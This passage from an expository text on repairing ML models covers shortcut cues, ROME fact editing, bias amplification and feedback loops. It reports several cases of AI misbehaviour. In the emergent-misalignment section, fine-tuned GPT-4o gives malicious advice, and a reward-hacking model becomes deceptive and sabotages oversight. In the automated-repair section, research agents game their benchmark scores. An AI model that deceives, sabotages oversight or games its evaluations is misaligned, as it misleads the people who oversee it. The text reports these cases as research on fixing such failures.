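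A method's apparent improvement also depends on the baseline. After fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, while Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9%. A new method that reached 75% would be 11.3 percentage points better than the first baseline but only 0.1 points better than the second. Developers should therefore tune ordinary training as carefully as the new method, and use the same validation data for both.

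### One shortcut replacing another

A model that stops using one cue may start using another. Suppose the ward that uses most of the markers also has an old X-ray machine that leaves a faint tint. The marker and the tint are either both present or both absent on 95% of X-rays, whatever the diagnosis. Once we know whether an X-ray has the marker, the tint adds no information about the diagnosis, so the best classifier gives the tint no weight.

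If developers penalise the marker, the classifier can come to rely on the tint instead. The tint appears on 86% of diseased patients' X-rays and 14% of healthy patients', which gives it log-odds of ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. The lungs' log-odds are 1.73, so the most accurate classifier that ignores the marker follows the tint whenever the two disagree. Erasing the marker would not change this classifier's predictions, so developers who used that as their test would wrongly conclude that the retraining had completely succeeded.

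Reweighting the groups avoids this problem. Once the marker is equally common in diseased and healthy patients, so is the tint, because it was related to the diagnosis only through the marker. But reweighting can strengthen other cues. Suppose 30 of the 50 diseased patients without markers were too ill to leave their beds and were X-rayed with a portable machine, which printed its name on their X-rays and no others. Before reweighting, the name appears on 6% of diseased patients' X-rays. Afterwards those 30 X-rays count as 150, or 30% of the diseased total, and the name becomes a much more useful shortcut.

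Small groups make such coincidences more likely. In the symmetric Camelyon17 data, Delzer and Bender found a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue, although they had meant colour to be the only misleading cue. Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others. After retraining, developers should therefore test again for the cue they set out to remove and search again for unknown cues.

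## Changing one behaviour without breaking others

Retraining a model to stop relying on a misleading cue can also worsen its predictions on unrelated cases, because the same parameters affect many behaviours. Unlike an additive model, an opaque model has no separate terms to edit, so nobody knows in advance what else a change will alter. Developers have to choose a repair that limits the damage and then measure what it broke.

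### Entangled inputs and stacked corrections

The principle of Sculley and colleagues that changing anything changes everything covers input features, training settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment. Suppose a hospital takes each patient's temperature in the ear and in the mouth, and trains a model to estimate the true temperature from both readings. The two thermometers are equally precise, but the ear thermometer always reads 1°C too low. The model learns roughly

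estimate = 0.5 × ear + 0.5 × mouth + 0.5

which is right on average. If a technician then repairs the ear thermometer, every estimate becomes half a degree too high. The input has improved and the output has got worse, because the model had adapted to the old error. Retraining would correct this. But if the hospital stopped using the mouth thermometer and retrained, the weight on the ear reading would roughly double, and so would the effect of any later fault in that thermometer.

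Combining several models does not restore local control. Suppose three models vote on each X-ray. Each is wrong on 20% of cases, but no two are wrong on the same case, so the majority is always right. Engineers then improve one model so that it is wrong on only 15% of cases, but a second model is also wrong on all of those cases. The vote is now wrong 15% of the time, although every model is at least as good as before.

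Sculley and colleagues also warn about stacking corrections on top of a model. Suppose a model overestimates children's risk of complications by 10 percentage points. Retraining it is slow, so another team trains a small second model that takes the first one's output and subtracts 10 points for children. A clinic with unusual patients then adds a third model. If someone later fixes the original model, the second model still subtracts its 10 points, and children's risks come out too low. Improving one part can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They recommend building the correction into the original model, with extra inputs that distinguish the special cases, or doing the extra work of creating a separate model.

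### The gorilla label in Google Photos

A correction made outside the model can also remain in place after the fault it was meant to address is gone. In 2015, software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, and promised to fix the problem. Two former employees later blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

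The newspaper tested Google Photos on 44 images eight years after the incident. The app found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. The only primates it could find were lemurs. Google confirmed that it had blocked labels for monkeys and apes because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

The block makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Google has repaired the underlying model. Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, also did not name a gorilla, but it returned photos of other gorillas as visual matches. This suggests that Google's technology could recognise the animal, but not that it would never again make the more serious error of confusing a person with one. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team at Google after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because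 people seldom need to search for gorillas and a repeat would be very harmful.

No later test of the block seems to have been published. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini models. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that its results are often inaccurate, so a failed search for a gorilla today would not show that the block remains.

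Another filter in the same app shows how crude a word-based rule can be. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" in his own photo library, but found the pictures by searching for "hemp". The report rests on one user's account, and Google had not replied by the time of publication. If the account is right, the filter blocked a harmless search and was easy to get around.

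### Choosing where to apply a patch

Developers can intervene at several points between a model's input and its output. The table compares the main options.

| Patch | What it changes | Where it applies | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rule or filter | The input or output | Wherever the rule matches | Blocks harmless cases and misses rewordings |
| Instruction in the prompt | The text the model reads | Conversations that include the instruction | The model may ignore it or apply it too widely |
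| Fine-tuning | Many parameters | The training examples and anything the model generalises them to | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Direct edit of weights | A few chosen parameters | Inputs that produce internal activity similar to the target's | Related facts may change, and damage can build up |
| Steering a feature | Internal activity while the model runs | Every answer for which steering is on | Other behaviours that use the feature change, and text can become incoherent |

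Filters, instructions and steering interventions leave the model's parameters unchanged. Developers can therefore withdraw them immediately, but the fault remains in the model, as it did with OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins. Fine-tuning and direct edits change the parameters, so developers need a saved copy of the old ones to undo the change.

Filters work well for outputs that are always unacceptable and easy to recognise, but poorly for misdiagnoses, because nobody can write a rule to catch wrong diagnoses without already knowing the right ones.

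### Editing a single fact with ROME

Direct editing comes closest to correcting one line of a program. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that changes a single fact in a language model.

The researchers first looked for where the model recalls facts. A language model processes text in small units called tokens and passes each one through many layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Finally, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its normal value, to see which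 states brought the answer back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed much more than attention at that position. Meng and colleagues therefore treated a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject. Multiplying k by a matrix of weights W gives a value Wk, which carries facts about the subject to later layers.

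To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Compute the key k* by averaging the model's internal activity at the last token of "Space Needle" after various short opening texts.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace the weights W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

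The matrix C records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the lookup now returns the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The last fraction measures the overlap between the two keys. If it is 0.1 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark's value moves by 10% of the full change. If it is zero, the value stays the same. This edit causes less total squared error in the values already stored in W than any other edit that stores the new value exactly.

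### Testing an edit for success, generality and locality

To test ROME, the researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. Success means the model now gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Generality is the same measure for reworded prompts. Locality measures whether the model still prefers the old answer for nearby subjects where it is still true, such as other things in Seattle. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements, with one edit at a time. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any parameter can move, and MEND trains a second network to predict the right change.

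| Method | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All four methods scored nearly perfectly on success, but they differed on the other two measures. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the false fact but also spread it to nearby subjects, and constrained fine-tuning often failed on reworded prompts. ROME did well on all three measures. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. MEND also changed the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine, while ROME left Millikan's field as it was.

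This locality test covers other subjects but not other facts about the same subject. ROME's key depends on the Space Needle, so a question about the tower's height or architect may also retrieve the new value. The penalty in the second step protects only one kind of sentence about the tower. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added a test for unrelated facts about the same subject and found that every mainstream editing method it examined was weak on at least one of the four properties tested.

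Some tests also make success look easier than it is. In teacher forcing, the tester includes the correct answer in the input and checks whether the model predicts each token of it. If the model gets the first token wrong, it still receives the right one before predicting the second, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. In real use, the model has to continue from its own mistake. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that scores fell for every editing method when the model generated its own answers, and fell furthest for the methods already doing worst.

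### Knock-on facts and thousands of edits

Editing a fact in a language model may not change the other answers that depend on it, whereas a programmer who changes a value in a database can expect every calculation that uses it to change too. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Researchers call "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" a multi-hop question because the answer combines two facts, the tower's city and that city's country. An edit may not even carry over to the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

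*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes an attempt to make one change more complete by inserting the same edit into several layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The researchers stopped at six layers because the model had begun to fail clearly on the ordinary CounterFact measures, which meant that the extra edits had reduced local control.

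Damage can also accumulate over many edits. If each edit moved an unrelated output by a small random amount, the movements would partly cancel, and 10,000 edits would typically move it about 100 times as far as one edit. If the edits all pushed in the same direction, they would move it 10,000 times as far. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports tests of a Llama 3 model's general abilities over 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100. The model had eight billion parameters. Its abilities declined as edits accumulated with ROME, fine-tuning and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts together. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, they held up at first but declined more noticeably after many edits. RLSEdit, the method the paper introduces, preserved them better, though its inventors ran the comparison.

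Repeated editing does not always make a model collapse. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that early edits made later ones more stable when the method included a step called lifelong normalisation, and that performance collapsed immediately without it. The paper attributes this stability to updates that stay limited in size and become almost perpendicular to one another, so that each barely disturbs the rest. But *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) still describes existing methods as either limited to memorising simple facts or unable to prevent degradation as edits accumulate. Editing may suit a few urgent corrections, but these results give little support for maintaining a whole model this way.

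### Emergent misalignment

A behaviour such as giving sound advice has no single subject to edit, so developers usually change it by fine-tuning, which can also affect unrelated behaviours. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

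Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned models on either the correct or the incorrect answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Only the models trained on incorrect answers showed broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a quick look at the training data might not reveal the danger.

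The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers, but its extent depended on the training. A model that learned to exploit its reward on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, without becoming broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent.

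To find a mechanism, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one by adding its direction to the internal activity at every token. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the faulty models. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, which is still a lot for a working product.

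These results suggest why narrow training has such broad effects. A model trained on bad car advice can fit it by learning many separate errors about cars, or by behaving more like a malicious character in general. If the model already represents such a character, that behaviour may be easier to learn than the separate errors. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, because a single score for each answer contains too little information to specify malicious behaviour in detail.

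The same lack of local control can help with repair. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that the researchers measured, and such examples could work even if they had nothing to do with alignment. It is encouraging that so few examples were enough, but the 44 test prompts cover only a small part of what a model does. A model that passes them could still misbehave in situations unlike both the prompts and the new training examples.

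### Automated repair of ten failures

Developers can try far more repairs if AI systems do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures in small open models. The failures included sycophancy, deception, social bias and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results.

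The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the proportion of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't win by making a large improvement on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

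To check for side effects, the researchers measured general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. On a test of 500 questions, a method that lowered the score from 60% to 52% would pass, because each interval extends more than four points either way and the two would overlap.

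The researchers also tested the repairs on a benchmark the agents never saw, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the unseen benchmark, the leading method improved on the unrepaired model for all ten failures. The selected methods also improved behaviour in almost all the conversation tests. These results are good evidence that the repairs work beyond the agents' own benchmarks.

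Experienced researchers found the task hard too. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the failures. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The comparison favoured the agents, who could revise their methods after seeing results and had about 150 attempts at each failure. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

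Fixing one failure can worsen another, and the three capability tests would not detect this. In another experiment, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers therefore had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together. They rejected any change that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse harmless requests more often. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and that they did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

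### Counting what a patch fixes and breaks

An average score can hide the damage from a patch, even on the cases that developers measure. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases, and the patch fixes 60 errors but breaks 40 cases that the old model got right. Accuracy still rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
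| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy on the 1,000 cases rises from 90% to 92%, but 40 of the new model's 80 errors are negative flips, cases that the old model got right. The negative-flip rate is therefore 40/1,000, or 4%. People who had learned to trust the old model on those cases may find the new one less reliable, even though it is more accurate overall.

The counts of fixes and breaks also help to judge whether the improvement is real. If the patch made no difference on average, each changed case would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a two-point improvement is weaker than it looks.

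Developers should then read the 40 broken cases and sort them by group, because 40 errors spread evenly over all patients may be tolerable, but 40 missed collapsed lungs would not be. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring changes in predictions slice by slice for this reason. The test set should include the original fault, variations of it, closely related cases and unrelated ones. For Google Photos, that would mean photos of Black people in varied lighting, photos of apes, and photos of cats and kangaroos. The block passes on the photos of people but fails on those of apes.

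Detecting rare damage requires many test cases. If a patch breaks none of 300 unrelated cases, the true rate of breakage could still be about 1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day might have 10,000 new errors daily.

### Reducing negative flips

One way to reduce negative flips is to penalise the new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average difference between the two models' outputs on those cases

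A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but leaves less room for improvement, and it can also preserve the fault. At the first hospital, replacing the marker model with the lung model corrects errors on 85 X-rays but introduces errors on 135, a negative-flip rate of 13.5%. The marker model was right only where the marker agreed with the diagnosis, so a strong penalty on those cases would teach the new model to follow the marker. Developers who are removing a shortcut should calculate the penalty on examples from balanced groups and expect to lose some correct answers that depended on the shortcut.

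Other negative flips come from the randomness of training. Suppose copies of a model trained with different random seeds each independently have an 80% chance of getting a certain case right. Replacing one copy with another then causes a negative flip 16% of the time. If both the old and the new system take a majority vote among 11 copies, the chance falls to about 1%. Voting takes 11 times as much computation for every prediction, and it does not correct errors that all the copies of the new model share.

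Developers can also keep the old model and send only certain cases to the new one, such as X-rays from the second hospital. No other patient's result can change. But the developers must then maintain two models and a rule that chooses between them. If that rule is a learned model, they have added another stacked correction.

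## Measuring whether a model amplifies bias in its data

A repair can fix more cases than it breaks and still leave errors that are all in the same direction. If a photo-tagging model mistakes ten men for women and ten women for men, its output contains the right number of each. If it instead mistakes twenty men for women, it is just as accurate but overcounts women by twenty.

Suppose women appear in 67% of the cooking photographs in a training set. A model that labels 67% of new cooking photographs "woman" reproduces the skew, and one that labels 84% "woman" amplifies it. If users post photographs with the model's labels and developers collect them as training data, this creates a feedback loop in which the next model learns from a larger skew. Adjusting the model can reduce amplification, but it won't stop the feedback loop unless developers also control where their new data come from.

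### Why accurate guessing enlarges a skew

Suppose nothing in the photographs indicated the cook's sex. The most accurate model would predict "woman" every time and be right 67% of the time, so the share of women would rise from 67% in the data to 100% in the output. A model that predicted "woman" at random for 67% of the photographs would preserve the original share, but its accuracy would be 11 percentage points lower, at 0.67² + 0.33² = 56%.

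The bias grows when the system turns a probability into a single answer. Ordinary training would lead this model to give each photograph a 67% chance of showing a woman, which is correct. But if the system always chooses the likelier answer, it labels every photograph as showing a woman, even though 33% do not.

Most photographs do contain clues. If half showed the cook clearly and half gave no clue, the most accurate model would answer "woman" for 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of them. But the most accurate model doesn't always amplify bias. If every photograph contained a clue that was right 80% of the time for both sexes, it would follow the clue and answer "woman" for only 0.67 × 80% + 0.33 × 20% ≈ 60%.

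### Men and women in labelled photographs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in two image models. One learned from imSitu, a data set that records the activity in each photograph and who is doing it. The other used COCO, the collection of everyday scenes mentioned earlier, and learned to recognise 66 kinds of object and the sex of the people with them.

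For each activity or object, the researchers compared the proportion of men in the training labels with the proportion in the model's predictions for new images. Men were 33% of the cooks in training but 16% in the predictions. Men's share of people serving fell from 40.2% to 12.2%. On average, predictions shifted towards the sex that was more common in training by 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 points for objects. Where one sex made up more than 70% of the training examples, the average shift was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects.

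Their correction leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its answers to a whole batch of images. For each activity, it tries to keep the predicted share of men close to b, their share in the training data:

b − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b + 0.05

If the predictions break this limit, the method lowers the score of the overrepresented answer and predicts again, up to 100 times. On test images, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects. Accuracy on activities barely changed, from 24.14% to 24.01%. For cooking, the predicted share of men rose only slightly, from 16% to 20%. The method needs no labels for the new images, but it assumes they contain the same mix of people as the training data.

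### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 measure could count an increase in bias as a decrease. It treated an object as associated with men if they made up more than half of the people pictured with it. Men were 56% of the people with ovens in COCO, but COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens were associated with women. The model lowered the men's share by 10 points, which exaggerated that association, but the 2017 measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

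Their replacement covers every pair of a group a and a label t:

amplification = average of s × [P(model predicts t | a) − P(t is true | a)]

Here s is +1 if a and t occur together more often than by chance, meaning P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and −1 otherwise. In the two-hospital example, 90% of patients with markers and 10% of those without are diseased. The marker model predicts disease for 100% of patients with markers and 0% of those without, so its amplification is +0.10. The lung model predicts 78% and 22%, which gives −0.12. A perfectly accurate model would score zero, so the lung model's negative score comes from its errors, not from extra fairness.

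This formula measures how a person's group affects the predicted label. Swapping a and t measures how the label affects the predicted group. Zhao and colleagues had reported that men made up 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data but 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, below the true rate of 0.32%, but predicted "man" for 78% of the images that actually contained keyboards. The amplification therefore seemed to come from predicting sex rather than detecting keyboards. They suggest that many systems could avoid this by writing "person" instead of predicting sex.

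The model also labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off to correct the overall proportion, and amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The more elaborate correction had reduced it only to 0.021. Developers should check the cut-off before trying anything more complicated. *DPA* (2024) keeps the directional definition but estimates each association by training another model to predict the label from the group, or the group from the label.

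### Choosing a baseline

When a language model fills in the blank in "The [blank] went on a walk", many answers are acceptable, so there is no true rate to compare with. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, on occupations and pronouns. The table shows how the same outputs score against four baselines.

| Baseline | Amplification in the choice of pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
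| Equal use of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US employment statistics | −0.125 |

FitBERT can appear to increase or reduce bias, depending on the baseline. It favoured "he" overall, which exaggerated the skew for some occupations and reduced it for others. An average across occupations hides these opposite errors, so an audit should report each occupation separately.

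Image generators raise the same problem, because a request for a picture of a doctor has no single correct result. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can underrepresent darker skin. Whether this counts as amplification depends on the auditor's baseline, which could be the training images or the population the pictures are supposed to represent.

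A model can be unfair without amplifying bias. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification between two racial groups for most cut-offs. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated a much larger share of one group as high-risk. The measure also relies on the labels being correct, so it would not have detected the fault in the health-cost algorithm.

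### Model size, training time and data

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested when amplification occurs. They divided image categories into two arbitrary classes and inverted the colours of some images, more often in one class than in the other, so that a network could use inversion as a clue to the class. The networks consistently amplified this correlation when it was neither absent nor nearly perfect.

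Amplification was lowest in networks of medium capacity. The researchers suspect that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can learn both cues and use inversion to become more confident. Accuracy peaked when the penalty on large parameters was 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so tuning only for accuracy would have left some avoidable amplification.

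Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to recognise inversion but not yet the objects. It then declined, and rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, making the group harder to recognise than the class, the networks initially reduced the skew. Very small training sets produced little amplification, probably because the networks failed to learn the correlation. Once the sets reached a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification.

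These were small networks with artificial groups, and the results may not apply elsewhere. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), a mathematical analysis of simplified models, predicts that longer training increases amplification in large models and decreases it in small ones. Developers therefore need to measure amplification at several points in training. They also need to use several random seeds. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each and found that amplification varied too much between runs to rank the three kinds.

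### Unequal accuracy in cancer diagnosis

A model can also make more mistakes about some groups than others, which a comparison of output rates may miss. A team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School tested four models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides, using slides from 20 types of cancer, and published the results in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. According to the school's own account, Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, performance differed by patients' race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients.

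One cause was that the training data contained fewer slides from some groups. But gaps sometimes remained when groups had similar numbers of slides, and the researchers proposed two further explanations. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models get better at diagnosing them in those groups. The models may also detect mutations that often accompany a type of cancer and use them as a shortcut, which works less well in populations where those mutations are rarer.

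The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, adds a training objective that emphasises differences between cancer types and plays down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by about 88% without requiring perfectly representative data, which is encouraging. But a gap can shrink because diagnoses improve for the worse-served group or because they get worse for the other, so a hospital should ask for each group's accuracy before and after the change.

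### Whether equal outputs cost accuracy

Critics of such corrections object that equalising outputs can force a model to make mistakes. If 67% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, a model that labels exactly half of the cooks "woman" must mislabel at least 17% of the photographs. These mistakes matter more when a model allocates jobs or loans. Hall and colleagues point out that reducing a skew in favour of one group may mean rejecting qualified members of that group while accepting similarly qualified members of another.

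Removing amplification is a weaker requirement than equalising outputs. A perfectly accurate model does not amplify bias, so removing amplification conflicts with accuracy only where the model is uncertain. The loss of accuracy there can be serious, as in the cooking calculation, where it falls from 67% to 56%, although a photo-tagging system can avoid the conflict by leaving the label blank. If the labels record past discrimination, matching them less accurately may be an improvement.

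Making a model less dependent on demographic information may also do little harm to its performance. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* tested a model that reads pathology reports and predicts where a cancer is. The researchers removed the internal features that it shared with a model for predicting race. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients. The changes varied more in smaller groups, which had too few patients for a precise estimate, so the objection could still hold for them.

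### A feedback loop in predictive policing

Predictive-policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Patrols discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

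Suppose the officer would discover a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. The researchers assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so B should get 11/21 = 52.4% of them. But new records depend on where the officer goes as well as on crime. If B has a share p of the balls, its expected share of new ones is

0.11p / [0.11p + 0.10(1 − p)]

This is 52.4% when p is 50%, 62.3% when p is 60% and 90.8% when p is 90%. B's share of new balls is always a little higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two crime rates were equal, the urn would settle at a random proportion that depended on the starting records.

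To stop this, the officer draws another ball after discovering a crime and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. The chances of adding a ball are then

red: (1 − p) × 0.10 × p

black: p × 0.11 × (1 − p)

Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so new records are added in the ratio 10 to 11 regardless of where the patrols have been. For example, if an officer spent 900 days in A and 100 in B, and each had a 10% crime rate, there would be about 90 records from A and 10 from B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's would leave about nine from each. Developers could avoid discarding so much data by weighting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol in its area.

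Including crimes that residents report also helps, because these reports don't depend on patrols. If they had half the weight and reflected the true crime rates, the researchers' formula would give B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The remaining error grows with the difference in crime rates, so it is largest when the software would be most useful.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, with data from Oakland, California. They used two districts, the first of which should have received 56.7% of patrols based on estimated drug use. PredPol's allocations fluctuated wildly and did not settle at that figure, but with the correction they fluctuated around it. The researchers assumed that police discover crime in proportion to its true rate. They acknowledge that real crime records are skewed and that their correction might therefore fail.

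### When retraining on a model's outputs stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that help to label their successors' training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Let δ be the most that a model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. The total amplification then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

To see why, suppose the loop has settled and the training data have an excess bias of x. The examples that people labelled have no excess, and those that the model labelled have x + δ. The average is x = k(x + δ)/(m + k), so x = δk/m. The model adds another δ, which gives the formula. If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 points when the model supplies 80% of new labels and 4 points when it supplies half, and there is no limit when people supply no new labels.

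The formula assumes that δ doesn't grow as data accumulate and that the model doesn't affect which inputs arrive. Predictive policing violates the second assumption.

In one experiment, half the images showed dogs and the model supplied 80% of the new labels. After 90 rounds, the predicted share of dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. Accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias. Results on the imSitu data were much less stable. In activities where women were about 70% of the people, the first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time, and the model after 16 rounds did so 97% of the time.

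Taori and Hashimoto also retrained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on its own text. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks in its answers rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. As in the cooking example, sampling roughly preserves proportions, whereas choosing the most likely answer can exaggerate them. A similar loop may have helped to spread mentions of goblins in the output of OpenAI's models.

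### Monitoring a model after release

These results suggest a procedure for monitoring a model in use:

1. For each prediction, log the model version, the source of the input, the score before the cut-off, the final answer, and whether a person saw or changed it.
2. When the true outcome becomes known, log who recorded it and whether the prediction affected their chance of doing so.
3. Ask people to state their own demographic group where this is appropriate, because nobody can measure amplification between groups without it.
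4. Have people label a small random sample without seeing the model's answers, and store it separately.
5. Compare the model's output rates and error rates with that sample at regular intervals, group by group.

The training data provide another useful baseline, but the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose women were 67% of the cooks in the training photographs but are 50% of the cooks in users' photographs today, and the model labels 60% of today's cooks "woman". The model appears to reduce the skew compared with the training data, but it overstates the share of women among today's cooks.

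The random sample must be large enough to detect the changes that matter. For a share near 67%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 percentage points either way with 100 photographs and 3 points with 1,000. With 100 photographs, auditors would detect a rise to 84% but probably not a rise to 72%. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that disparities can be larger where groups overlap, such as among Black female patients, so auditors may need to collect extra cases from those groups.

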